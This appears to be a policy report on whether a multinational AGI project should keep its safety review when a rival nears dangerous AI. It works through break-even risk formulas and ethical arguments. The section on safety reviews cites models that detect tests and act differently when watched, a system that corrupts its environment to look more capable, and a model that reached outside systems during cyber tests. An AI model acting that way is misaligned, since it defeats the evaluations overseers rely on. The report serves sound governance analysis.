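# Whether AI safety review should be exempt from suspension when a rival nears dangerous capability

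## The decision about safety review in a joint AI project

A joint AI project is an effort by several states or organisations to build very powerful AI under shared control, in which the partners can veto major steps. Its rules would normally require a safety review, meaning the tests, analysis and verdict that decide whether a model is safe enough to train further, use internally or deploy. If the partners hear that a rival outside the project is close to a dangerous system, some may want to suspend the vetoes so that the project can act first. Suspension means proceeding without a check that the rules normally require, and a motion to suspend every check would include the safety review. The partners can prevent this by agreeing in advance to an exemption that keeps the safety review in force even when they suspend the other checks.

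No such project exists, but there are detailed proposals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led project among allied countries, partly because a single country's project would have stronger incentives to deploy quickly and could provoke other states into racing and taking shortcuts on safety. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan has nine founding members (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) and gives the United States 52% of the votes. Deploying a model counts as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at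 least two-thirds of the founding members. The United States could therefore block a deployment alone, as could any four founding members together. The leaders of every founding member would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, so even if the members voted to suspend their vetoes, each leader might still be able to stop a deployment physically. The paper says many of these details are likely to be wrong and offers them as something definite to criticise.

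Both plans rely on a lead over competitors. Forethought hopes that pooled resources would give the partners enough of a lead to slow down or pause at dangerous moments, but admits that an international bureaucracy might fall behind. If a rival has caught up, the partners have lost the time they had counted on for careful review.

The closest real examples are AI companies' safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts twelve of them. They typically provide for tests during training, before deployment and afterwards. Some have contained an exception for when a rival nears dangerous capability, beginning with Anthropic's 2023 policy, which provided for an "extreme emergency". But a company can rewrite its own policy without an outside partner's consent, so these policies are better evidence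 of how people word an exception than of how partners would behave under one.

### What a safety review consists of

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a review process for a project under the US government alone, and most of it would carry over to a joint one. The developers have to stop at checkpoints before and after the main phase of training, before anyone inside the project uses the model, and before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical teams present a safety case to a board of technical experts, and the project continues only if a supermajority agrees. A separate team estimates the probability of each catastrophe that might result from continuing.

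The decision centres on the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries and puts the burden of proof on the developer. American nuclear regulators, for instance, expect developers to show that a reactor design would have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet show anything comparable for a very advanced AI model. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges this but still keeps the standard, and concludes that pauses are likely. A partner voting for a strict review should also expect pauses, some of them at bad moments.

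The checkpoints start well before deployment because a model can do harm while it is still in the laboratory. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI tightened its internal controls in August 2026 after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Company rules do not always cover models before deployment. The risk assessment in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models, but covers internal use only in some cases.

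Developers can build a dangerous model without noticing, in large part because they train it by rewarding behaviour that looks good to whoever is scoring it. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky 2022) gives the example of an AI system that writes code that seems to work but also corrupts the development environment, so that the code appears to perform better than it does. If the scorers miss this, they reinforce it. If they catch and penalise it, the system may learn to stop or to misbehave only where nobody will catch it, and it is hard to tell from the outside which it has learned.

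Current models can often distinguish a test from real use, so testing may not settle whether a model is safe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment for this reason. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that had a near-zero rate of misbehaviour on its tests but misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment (whether it pursues what its developers intend) because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. The paper also relays a caution that some measurements of this awareness may be picking up the format of the prompts.

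Reviewers can still learn something from tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on work by the British government's AI Security Institute, examined whether models would sabotage safety research and found some evidence that the ones it tested would not. It adds that they might do so in settings it did not test. A good result like this lowers the probability of a catastrophe, but reviewers may disagree widely about how much.

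### What a motion to suspend could mean

A motion that only suspends the vetoes leaves open what happens to the review. The project might skip it, which would save all the time the tests would have taken, but the partners would then vote knowing only what the developers happened to learn about the model while building it.

The project might instead shorten the review, keeping the quick tests and dropping the slow ones. What the partners learn then depends on which tests it drops. If a briefing gives the result in a single line, a shortened review that found no problem can also look much like a full one.

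A third possibility is that the reviewers finish their work and deliver an adverse verdict, but the partners go ahead anyway. This is an override and not, strictly speaking, a suspension, because the review has taken place. An override saves no testing time, but it saves the time the developers would need to repair or retrain the model, which could well be longer. The partners also know as much as they can about the risk they are accepting.

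Urgency does not support skipping, shortening and overriding a review equally. If the review needs six more weeks and the rival may deploy in two, a power to override is useless because there will be no verdict in time, so the partners who want speed must argue for skipping or shortening the review. If the review has ended with an unfavorable verdict and the rival is still two months away, it is too late to skip or shorten it, and anyone who wants to proceed has to say openly that the risk is worth taking. A rule that forbids skipping but permits overrides is therefore much stricter than it first appears.

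Overriding a review's verdict and suspending the review also affect different parts of the process. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which distinguished risk assessment (describing the danger as accurately as possible) from risk management (the value judgement about what to do). Partners who override a verdict are managing a risk that someone has assessed, whereas partners who suspend the review have to make the value judgement without an assessment.

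A safety review may end in an adverse verdict because the reviewers found a danger, or because the developers could not show that there was none. Under the standard that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends, either result stops the project. Partners in a hurry will find it much easier to vote to overrule a verdict based on missing proof than one based on a discovered danger, and given the state of the science, missing proof may be the more common reason. If drafters treat the two kinds of verdict alike, they should do so deliberately.

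### Safety vetoes and political vetoes

A partner uses a safety veto because it doubts that the model works as intended, whereas a political veto concerns who gains. Several of the major decisions in Forethought's plan are political in this sense, including which company gets the development contract, who may own and commercialise the resulting intellectual property, and whether to exclude a country that wants to join.

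When a rival is close, partners who disagree about shares can postpone the dispute and compensate the loser later, if all of them stand to lose more to the rival. But they need to settle whether the model is safe before they deploy it. A catastrophe would also harm countries outside the project, which had no vote. These differences are the main reason for exempting only the safety review, rather than every veto or none. Political vetoes still protect something serious. Forethought wants them partly to keep any single country from controlling AI far beyond human ability, and a government seeking that control would find an emergency motion to suspend them convenient.

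In practice the two kinds overlap. Forethought's plan requires the same two-thirds vote for deployment decisions, constraints on the model's intended character, and intellectual property, so partners who suspended that voting rule would also suspend the safety veto. One proposed constraint is that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. Whether to adopt it is a political question, but finding out whether the finished model has a hidden loyalty requires testing.

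Hastings-Woodhouse tries to keep safety and strategy apart by giving the board authority over technical safety only and leaving strategy to other bodies, but admits that there is no clear line between them, since worry about competitors could unintentionally shift the board's tolerance for risk. A partner that fears losing influence may also present its complaint as a safety concern, and an exemption would make this more tempting because the safety veto would be the only one left. A drafter who wants the exemption therefore has to say who decides whether an objection is about safety, and a board of experts is a more natural choice than the partners' own delegates.

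### The two arguments

The case for keeping the review is that a rival's progress does not make the project's own model any safer. Whether the model pursues what its developers intended depends on how they built and trained it. Deploying the model without review adds a second danger to the one from the rival's system, which remains as dangerous as before unless the deployment stops it. The project's model can defend people against that system only if it does what its operators want, and the review is how they would find out whether it does.

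Defenders of the review also distrust decisions made under this kind of pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes an OpenAI research scientist, Alex Zhao, who compared the current race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. *Who's Driving?* (2025) argues that states and companies in a race may deploy untested systems, and that the mere perception of a rival's progress could start a conflict. If that is right, a false report of a rival's progress could damage the review as much as a true one.

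Those who would suspend the review can accept everything said about the model. They object that the partners are responsible for reducing the total danger, and that their own system is only part of it. If the rival is reckless, its success could be worse than a hurried, partly reviewed deployment by people who at least tried to be careful. More testing is useful only while it can still affect the outcome, which it cannot do once the rival's system has caused a catastrophe. On this view, a partner who insists on the full review is also taking a risk, but the risk comes from the rival's system instead of the project's.

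A milder version of this worry is already common. Axios reports a fear among US companies and policymakers that slowing down alone would cede the lead to China, where open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) are closing the gap. Losing the lead to a competent rival may be a heavy political loss, but to justify going without a safety review, the partners would have to expect something much worse than the rival coming first.

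### Action risk and inaction risk

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses two terms, action risk and inaction risk, that fit the two dangers in this debate. He imagines a cautious AI company called Magma, which has good reason to think it can develop transformative AI within a year. Magma faces action risk, the risk that its own system causes a catastrophe, because it may have unknowingly trained the system to pursue unintended goals. If Magma holds back, it faces inaction risk, the risk that someone else's system causes a catastrophe because Magma did not act. He suspects that inaction risk could be the greater of the two, since whoever deploys instead of Magma may well be less careful.

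Karnofsky argues that Magma should try to reduce both action risk and inaction risk. A powerful system that is relatively safe could find and patch security holes before a dangerous system exploits them, speed up alignment research, or help governments detect and stop reckless projects. All of these uses require the system to be reasonably safe first, so the example supports skipping the review less than the phrase "inaction risk" might suggest. Karnofsky also gives Magma between six months and two years before there is much chance of anyone else deploying such a system. The partners in a joint project would be voting on suspension because they believed most of this time had gone, and several governments would have to agree, whereas Magma has a single management.

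*Planning for extreme AI risks*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reuses the company Magma in a scenario set in early 2025, in which Magma is uncertain how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. That uncertainty makes trying to shut down all development less appealing, because a shutdown looks most promising if safety is very hard to achieve. This difficulty, called alignment difficulty, also matters to the vote on suspension. It covers how hard it is to make a powerful system reliably pursue what its developers intend, and how hard it is to tell whether it does.

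Karnofsky has also compared the situation to a race through a minefield, where a runner who moves too fast may set off a mine that kills everyone. In principle, a developer should deploy when the expected loss from holding back exceeds the expected loss from going ahead. He can imagine a careful developer knowingly taking a real risk with a possibly misaligned system because others were about to deploy something worse. He would set a high bar for this and keep it as a last resort, since any developer is likely to be biased towards thinking the world is better off if it goes first.

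## Comparing the risk of hurrying with the risk of waiting

To compare the expected losses from hurrying and waiting, the partners have to write down what can go wrong in each case and how likely it is. The comparison below is this report's own illustration, not a published model. It uses five numbers and is simple enough to work through on paper during a meeting.

A full catastrophe counts as a loss of 1. The expected loss of a choice is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The five inputs are:

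- h, the chance that the project's system causes a catastrophe after a hurried review
- f, the chance that it does so after a finished review whose verdict the partners obey
- q, the chance that the rival deploys before the full review would end, if nothing stops it
- R, the expected loss if the rival deploys, as a share of a full catastrophe
- s, the chance that the project's deploying first, if it goes well, stops or neutralises the rival's dangerous system

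Even f is above zero, because reviewers can miss things. R combines two worries about the rival. Its system may cause a catastrophe, with probability r, or it may work as the rival intends and still leave the world worse off, with a loss of v. So R = r + (1 − r)v. Two partners can agree that R = 0.5 while fearing different things. One might think that the rival's system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and would otherwise do no harm (r = 0.5, v = 0). The other might put the chance of catastrophe at only 20%, but regard a world dominated by the rival as three-eighths as bad as a catastrophe (r = 0.2, v = 0.375).

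### The two expected losses

If the project hurries, its own system causes a catastrophe with probability h. If it doesn't, which has probability 1 − h, the deployment may still fail to stop the rival, with probability 1 − s. The rival then deploys with probability q, at an expected loss of R. The expected loss from hurrying is therefore

h + (1 − h)(1 − s)qR

If the project waits, the rival deploys first with probability q, again at an expected loss of R. Otherwise the reviewers finish, the partners obey the verdict, and the remaining risk is f. The expected loss from waiting is

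qR + (1 − q)f

The break-even risk is the value of h at which the two are equal. Setting them equal and collecting the terms in h gives

h × [1 − (1 − s)qR] = qR + (1 − q)f − (1 − s)qR

On the right-hand side, qR minus (1 − s)qR leaves sqR, so

break-even risk = [sqR + (1 − q)f] / [1 − (1 − s)qR]

If the partners think h is below this number, hurrying has the smaller expected loss. If they think it is above, they should wait.

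The same formula applies to overriding reviewers who have rejected a model. Here h is the risk of deploying the model as it is, f is the risk of deploying it after the developers have repaired it and the reviewers have approved it, and q is the chance that the rival deploys during the repairs.

### The argument that hurrying only adds a second risk

Defenders of the review start from the premise that a rival's progress makes the project's own model no safer. The formulas are consistent with this, since h does not depend on the rival. But the defenders' conclusion that hurrying only adds a second risk to the first also assumes that deploying first would not reduce the risk from the rival.

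If s = 0, the break-even risk becomes

(1 − q)f / (1 − qR)

R is at most 1, so qR is at most q, and 1 − qR is at least 1 − q. The break-even risk is therefore never higher than f. A hurried review is unlikely to leave the model safer than a finished one would, so h is at least f, and hurrying is never better than waiting. This holds regardless of how close the rival is or how bad its success would be.

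If s is above zero, the conclusion no longer follows from the premise, because some rival could be dangerous enough to push the break-even risk above f (a rival with R = 1 always does). For a given R, the break-even risk exceeds f once s is larger than f(1 − R) / [R(1 − f)]. With f = 0.05 and R = 0.5, this threshold is only about 5%. Exceeding it doesn't by itself justify hurrying, but the partners can then no longer rule out hurrying without considering how large h is.

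At the other extreme, s = 1, a successful deployment is certain to stop the rival. Hurrying then has the smaller expected loss when

h − f < q(R − f)

The left side is the extra risk from cutting the review short. The right side is the chance that the rival deploys first, multiplied by how much worse its deployment would be than the project's reviewed one. If the two deployments would be equally dangerous (R = f), the right side is zero and there is no case for hurrying, even if the rival is a week away. Those who want to suspend the review therefore have to show that the rival is close and that its system would be more dangerous than the project's reviewed one.

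*The Hopium Wars*, an essay against democracies racing for a lead in AGI, gives another reason to wait. It warns that in a race between the United States and China "the only winners will be machines". If nobody can control AGI, h is close to 1 and hurrying is the worse choice whatever the value of s. But this is a claim about the project's own system, and the partners would have believed it before they heard about a rival.

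### A worked example

Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of deploying before the review ends (q = 0.3), the project's system would carry a 5% risk after a full review (f = 0.05), and the rival's deployment would be, in expectation, half as bad as a catastrophe (R = 0.5). These are round numbers chosen to show how the formula works, not estimates.

If 1,000 projects in this position all wait, the rival comes first in 300 cases, a loss equivalent to 150 catastrophes. The review finishes in the other 700, but 35 of those (5%) still end in catastrophe. The total loss is equivalent to 185 catastrophes, an expected loss of 18.5%.

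If a successful deployment always stops the rival (s = 1), the only danger in hurrying comes from the project's own system. Hurrying is then no worse than waiting as long as the risk of that system causing a catastrophe is at most 18.5%, the break-even risk.

If it stops the rival only half the time (s = 0.5), the break-even risk falls to 11.9%, or 119 catastrophes in the 1,000 hurried deployments. Of the 881 that go well, about 440 leave the rival free to continue. The rival deploys in 30% of those, which adds the equivalent of 66 catastrophes and brings the total back to 185.

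If deploying first does nothing to stop the rival (s = 0), the break-even risk is 4.1%. The rival accounts for 144 of the 185, so the project's system can account for at most 41. Even the full review leaves a risk of 5%, so no hurried review could reduce it to 4.1%.

A partner who puts h at 15% should therefore vote to hurry if s = 1, because 15% is less than 18.5%. If s = 0.5 and the model, the review and the rival's schedule are unchanged, hurrying has an expected loss of 21.4%, so the partner should vote to wait.

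The table gives the break-even risk for other values of q, with f and R as before.

| Chance that deploying first stops the rival (s) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 18.5% | 32.0% |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 11.9% | 20.0% |
| 0 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 2.9% |

In the top two rows, news that the rival is closer strengthens the case for hurrying. In the bottom row, where the project cannot stop the rival, the same news weakens that case because the risk the project takes with its own system is less likely to gain anything. A report that the rival is weeks away is therefore not a reason to suspend the review until somebody has explained how deployment would stop the rival.

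### What the comparison leaves out

The bottom row partly depends on a simplification. The formula for waiting assumes that the project never deploys if the rival gets there first, and so avoids all risk from its own system. But the partners might finish the review and deploy anyway, perhaps to defend themselves. If they always did so unless the rival's system had already caused a catastrophe, the expected loss from waiting would be roughly qR + (1 − qR)f. The break-even risk at s = 0 would then be exactly f, or 5%, for any q. It would be 12.7% instead of 11.9% at s = 0.5, and 19.3% instead of 18.5% at s = 1. The argument for keeping the review still holds at s = 0, and the other results change little.

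The comparison also covers only one window of time, which ends when the full review would have ended. A rival that misses that window will still be there afterwards, whichever choice the project made, and the partners will probably have to vote again. Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams before he resigned, predicts in *Principles for the AGI Race* that AI companies will face a number of high-risk decisions as their systems improve, each time gambling on whether the system has become dangerous. If there is always another rival, partners who hurry because one is close should consider the cumulative risk. Five hurried deployments at a 10% risk each would have a 41% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, if the risks are independent, compared with 23% for five fully reviewed ones at 5% each.

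The formulas include only two options, but the partners may well have others. *Against racing to AGI*, a paper by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that supporters of the view that states should race in their own interest neglect the alternatives, underestimate the risks and overestimate the benefits. Saunders wants a serious attempt at negotiation even when it looks unlikely to work, because trying requires little compared with racing. He also suggests making it easier for the rival's researchers to emigrate. He mentions sabotage too, like the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, but only by a government and only against a party that is behaving recklessly.

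Suppose measures like these cut q from 0.3 to 0.2 while the reviewers carry on. The expected loss from waiting then falls from 18.5% to 14%. A hurried deployment with h at 15% looked justified at s = 1, but it no longer is. The partners should therefore compare hurrying with the best available way of waiting, which may not be the one they are using.

The inputs are guesses, and errors in some matter more than errors in others. At s = 1, overestimating q by ten percentage points raises the break-even risk by 4.5 points, while the same error in R raises it by 3. A partner torn between an h of 5% and 25% can use the average, 15%, because the expected loss from hurrying rises linearly with h. But this works only if the other inputs don't vary with h, and h, f and r would tend to change together because all three depend on how hard alignment is.

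### Whether the probabilities are too soft to use

Some people would refuse to use any such numbers in deciding how to vote. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have no sound basis for estimating the chance that AI causes human extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI, or anything much like it. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from physics and the record of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not impose burdensome policies on the public on that basis.

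Forecasters disagree widely about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median for people with a strong forecasting record was 0.38%. A strong record may not help much in deciding which estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell a perfect forecaster from one who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%.

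None of these people were estimating h, f or r for a particular model with test results in front of them. The partners would have more evidence, but they would also be guessing about a rival's secret programme, so the objection applies to them almost as strongly.

The best reply is that the partners have to vote anyway. Partners who vote to hurry are acting as if h were below the break-even risk, and those who vote to wait are acting as if it were above, even if they never write down a number. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as still useful for policy. In a committee, probabilities may be most useful for showing each partner which of the others' assumptions it rejects.

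Breakeven analysis is an established way of making decisions when some of the numbers are missing. Sunstein (2014), who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, recommends it in *The Limits of Quantification*. He says that when regulators cannot estimate a benefit, they should ask how large it would have to be to justify the cost. One of his examples is a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. On most reasonable assumptions, the rule's measurable benefits fell at least $200 million short of its costs. The US Department of Transportation went ahead, citing benefits it could not price, such as sparing parents the anguish of having killed their own child. Judging whether those benefits are worth at least $200 million is easier than estimating exactly what they are worth.

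Sunstein suggests three ways to keep this from becoming guesswork. Regulators can look for an upper or lower bound, or at comparable cases that already have an assigned value. If neither works, they can say what information is missing and under what conditions the policy would be justified, which he calls conditional justification.

If the partners cannot agree on R, they can set it to 1, the worst possible value, to get an upper bound on the break-even risk. With q = 0.3, f = 0.05 and s = 0.1, that bound is 8.9%. If nobody is prepared to say that the hurried review leaves a risk below 8.9%, the partners should wait, and they don't need to settle how bad the rival is.

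The partners might compare their decision with the first atomic test in 1945. Some of the scientists had worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead after calculations had ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt. Saunders thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance would probably have been too high. A break-even risk of 11.9% is more than a hundred times that. The partners may still decide to accept it, but it is far outside normal practice.

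Conditional justification is probably the most useful of the three for drafting a rule. The rule could require any motion to suspend the review to include a sentence such as "this is justified if the chance of stopping the rival is at least one half and the risk from our own system is below 12%", and to give the values of q, f and R behind it. Opponents would then know which claim to challenge, and investigators could later check what the partners had believed.

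*Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, a critical law-review reply to Sunstein, describes him as going beyond official US policy in his enthusiasm for the method. One danger is that someone who wants to hurry can adjust q and R until the break-even risk comes out just above the h that the developers have reported. It would help if one group estimated h and another estimated q, R and s, and if neither saw the other's figures before making its own estimates.

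Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented on their essay that such policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Waiting does well by both standards if deploying first cannot stop the rival at all (s = 0), because hurrying is then never better, whatever the other inputs are. With any larger s, hurrying can be better if the rival is dangerous enough, so the partners must again rely on estimates.

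### Whether causing a catastrophe is worse than allowing one

The formulas treat a catastrophe from the project's system and one from the rival's as equally bad. Many people would disagree, because the partners would have caused one and only failed to prevent the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out the dispute. James Rachels imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead. One drowns his cousin in the bath, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Rachels thought the two equally bad, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replied that both men may behave equally badly, but that it still takes much stronger reasons to justify doing harm than allowing it.

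Frances Kamm's version of the trolley problem illustrates Quinn's point. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it onto a track with five others. If doing harm were morally the same as allowing it, the bystander could choose either. Kamm thinks it is clear that the bystander must not turn the trolley. On this view, partners who expect the same loss from hurrying as from waiting should wait.

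They should also be careful with the excuse that the rival would have done it anyway. Frances Howard-Snyder describes an SS officer, Franz, who tortures someone to death, knowing that his colleague Hans would otherwise have done exactly the same. Franz is no less guilty because Hans was there. Some philosophers make an exception for speeding up a death that is already certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives the example of a rescuer who may cut the rope to a climber who is about to fall and drag the rescuer down too. That exception would not cover a disaster caused by the project's own system, because in the worked example the rival deploys only 30% of the time, and even then catastrophe is not certain.

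A partner who takes this seriously can put it into the formula. Let k be how many times worse it is to cause a catastrophe than to allow one. Both h and f need the extra weight, since the project would also be the cause if its fully reviewed system failed. The break-even risk becomes

[sqR + k(1 − q)f] / [k − (1 − s)qR]

If causing a catastrophe is twice as bad as allowing one (k = 2) and the other numbers stay the same, the highest acceptable risk from a hurried deployment falls from 18.5% to 11% at s = 1, and from 11.9% to 7.5% at s = 0.5. If causing one is ten times as bad (k = 10), the limit at s = 1 is 5%, the same as the risk that remains after a full review. Someone who holds that view should therefore reject every hurried deployment in this example, unless the hurried review is as good as the full one. Someone who thinks causing a catastrophe is only twice as bad may still accept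 some.

Saunders reaches a similar standard by different reasoning. He opposes imposing serious risks on others unless the benefits exceed the harms by a wide margin, because the calculation could be wrong. A ratio of 1.1 is not enough for him, but 10 might be. At s = 1, hurrying removes a 15-point loss from the rival, so a tenfold margin allows it to add only 1.5 points to the 3.5 that the project's own system contributes if the partners wait, which again gives a limit of 5%. He also says that he fears the harms of action more than those of inaction, which he thinks appropriate when a failure is unrecoverable. This is less convincing here because a catastrophe from the rival's system would be just as unrecoverable.

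Critics of such duties object that they let people avoid doing wrong themselves while the world gets much worse. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) notes that some philosophers who accept these duties still allow a moral constraint to give way, especially when that is the only way to avoid catastrophe. To judge whether it is the only way, the partners would need to consider the alternatives that the formulas leave out.

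The best reply to the trolley comparison is that trolley cases have different people on the two tracks. A bystander who turns the trolley saves some people but kills others who would otherwise have lived. If either the hurried AI system or the rival's might kill nearly everyone, the same people are on both tracks. When hurrying does have the smaller expected loss, it makes each of them safer, and it is hard to see who would have an objection strong enough to stop it.

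This reply works for the partner who fears that the rival's system will go out of control (r = 0.5, v = 0). It works much less well for a partner who mostly fears that the system will obey the rival (r = 0.2, v = 0.375). The harm counted in v would fall mainly on the partners' countries, as lost power and security, while a failure of the project's system could kill people everywhere. Without v, R is only 0.2, and the break-even risk at s = 1 drops from 18.5% to 9.5%. People in countries with little to fear from the rival's success could reasonably insist on the lower figure.

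## Which assumptions about alignment difficulty decide the answer

Partners who agree about how close the rival is can still vote differently, because they may disagree about how hard it is to make a powerful AI system safe. That disagreement affects h, f and r together. It also covers several separate questions, so two people who both call alignment "hard" may have reasons that support opposite votes.

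### What "hard" can mean

Four questions about difficulty matter for the vote:

- How often does ordinary training produce a dangerous system? The more often it does, the higher h is.
- Do tests reveal the danger? If they do, f is well below h.
- Can the developers fix it in the time available? If they can, waiting ends with a system the project can deploy. If they can't, the project has nothing to deploy and the rival is still at work.
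- Does the rival face the same problem? A rival that trains its system in much the same way but with less care will probably have an r at least as high as the project's h.

The answers about training and tests combine simply. Let d be the chance that ordinary training produces a dangerous system, and t the share of dangerous systems that a full review catches. If the partners skip the review, h = d. If they finish it and obey the verdict, only the systems it misses get through, so f = d(1 − t). The difference is

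h − f = dt

A safety review reduces risk most when training often produces dangerous models and tests can detect the danger. It reduces risk little if training rarely goes wrong, or if training often goes wrong in ways the tests can't detect.

How much a full review would reduce a model's risk matters more than how high that risk is. Suppose q = 0.3, s = 1 and R = 0.58. Project A's model has a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe, which a full review could only reduce to 28%. Project B's model has a 22% risk, which a full review would reduce to 2%. Project A faces an expected loss of 30% if it hurries and 37% if it waits, so it should hurry. Project B faces 22% if it hurries and 18.8% if it waits, so it should wait, even though its model is safer.

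People who are pessimistic about alignment do not always support safety review. Someone who thinks that powerful AI is very dangerous and that tests cannot detect the danger has little reason to defend the tests. That person probably wants nobody to deploy powerful AI, which is a different proposal from exempting review from suspension.

If the rival uses similar methods, a bad test result is also evidence about the rival's system. This is a weak reason to hurry, though partners who favour hurrying might argue that the worse their own model looks, the more urgent it is to stop the rival. With q = 0.3 and v = 0.3, raising r by ten percentage points raises the break-even risk by only 2.1 points, because the rival may not deploy in time and its success would have been bad anyway. If h also rises by ten points, the bad result favours waiting.

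### An easy, a middle and a hard case

The table compares three possible worlds. In all of them, the rival has a 30% chance of deploying before the review ends (q = 0.3), a successful deployment by the project always stops the rival (s = 1), and a rival whose system works as intended causes 30% of the loss a catastrophe would (v = 0.3). The figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

| | Easy | Middle | Hard |
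|---|---|---|---|
| Risk after a hurried review (h) | 2% | 25% | 90% |
| Risk after a full review (f) | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Risk from the rival's system (r) | 3% | 40% | 95% |
| Expected loss if the rival deploys (R) | 32.1% | 58% | 96.5% |
| Break-even risk | 10.3% | 20.9% | 32.5% |
| Better choice | Hurry | Wait | Wait |
| Hurrying becomes better when q exceeds | 3% | 38% | 93% |

The last row comes from rearranging the condition for s = 1, which shows that hurrying is better when q is greater than (h − f) / (R − f).

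In the easy case, the argument against waiting is mostly political, because it depends on how much harm the partners think the rival's success would do. Of the 10.3 points of expected loss from waiting, 8.7 come from the possibility that the rival's system works and the rival gets its way. If the partners thought the rival's success would do no harm (v = 0), the break-even risk would fall to 1.6%, which is below h, and they should wait.

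In the middle case, the answer depends on details the partners are unlikely to know well. At q = 0.3 they should wait, but at q = 0.5 the break-even risk is 31.5%, so they should hurry. An intelligence report could easily move q that far. The quality of the review matters as much. If the review left a risk of 11% instead of 5%, hurrying would be slightly better even at q = 0.3.

In the hard case, f is low because the reviewers find that the model is dangerous and the partners don't deploy it, rather than because the review makes the model safe. The remaining 5% is the chance that the reviewers wrongly approve a model that then causes a catastrophe. Most of the expected loss from waiting, 29 points out of 32.5, comes from the rival.

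If the rival is certain to deploy (q = 1), the break-even risk in the hard case rises to 96.5%. Hurrying then has a lower expected loss than waiting, 90% against 96.5%, but the partners would be accepting a 90% chance of catastrophe. If they could instead halve the rival's chance of deploying, the expected loss from waiting would fall to about 51%. Therefore, only stopping the rival by some means other than the project's own model would reduce the expected loss much.

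The same is true when q starts at 0.3, because that figure covers only the period of the review. If the review rejects the system, the project has nothing usable while the rival continues, and q will keep rising unless somebody finds a fix or stops the rival. Waiting is still right in the hard case, but mainly because it leaves time for something else to work.

### Voting without knowing which case is true

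The partners will not know which case they are in. They can give each one a probability and average the expected losses.

Waiting leaves them 8.3 points worse off than hurrying in the easy case but 57.6 points better off in the hard case, a difference about seven times as large. If they are sure that one of these two cases holds, waiting is better once the probability they give the hard case exceeds 8.3 / (8.3 + 57.6), or about 13%.

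A partner who is 80% confident that alignment is easy should therefore vote to wait. With the other 20% on the hard case, hurrying has an expected loss of 19.6% and waiting 14.8%. Waiting is better even though the partner thinks alignment is probably easy, in which case hurrying would be right, because hurrying when alignment is hard loses much more than waiting when it is easy.

Including the middle case makes little difference, since hurrying and waiting have nearly equal expected losses there. With probabilities of 70% for easy, 25% for middle and 5% for hard, the expected losses are 12.2% for hurrying and 14.1% for waiting, so the partners should hurry. Moving ten points from easy to hard raises the losses to 21.0% and 16.3%, so they should wait. Much of the debate therefore depends on whether the probability of the hard case is 5% or 15%, and nobody has a method precise enough to tell.

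The 13% threshold depends on the other inputs too.

| Change to the inputs | Credence in the hard case above which waiting is better |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| The rival is more likely to deploy in time (q = 0.5) | 27% |
| The rival's success would do less harm (v = 0.1) | 4% |
| Deploying first stops the rival only half the time (s = 0.5) | 6% |
| The full review is much less reliable in the hard case (f = 0.5) | 24% |

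The last row is the most awkward for defenders of the review. If the review caught nothing in the hard case, so that f was also 90%, hurrying would be slightly better than waiting in both cases, and no credence in the hard case would justify waiting. A partner who wants to use the hard case as a reason to wait must also believe that the reviewers would recognise it.

### Where people stand

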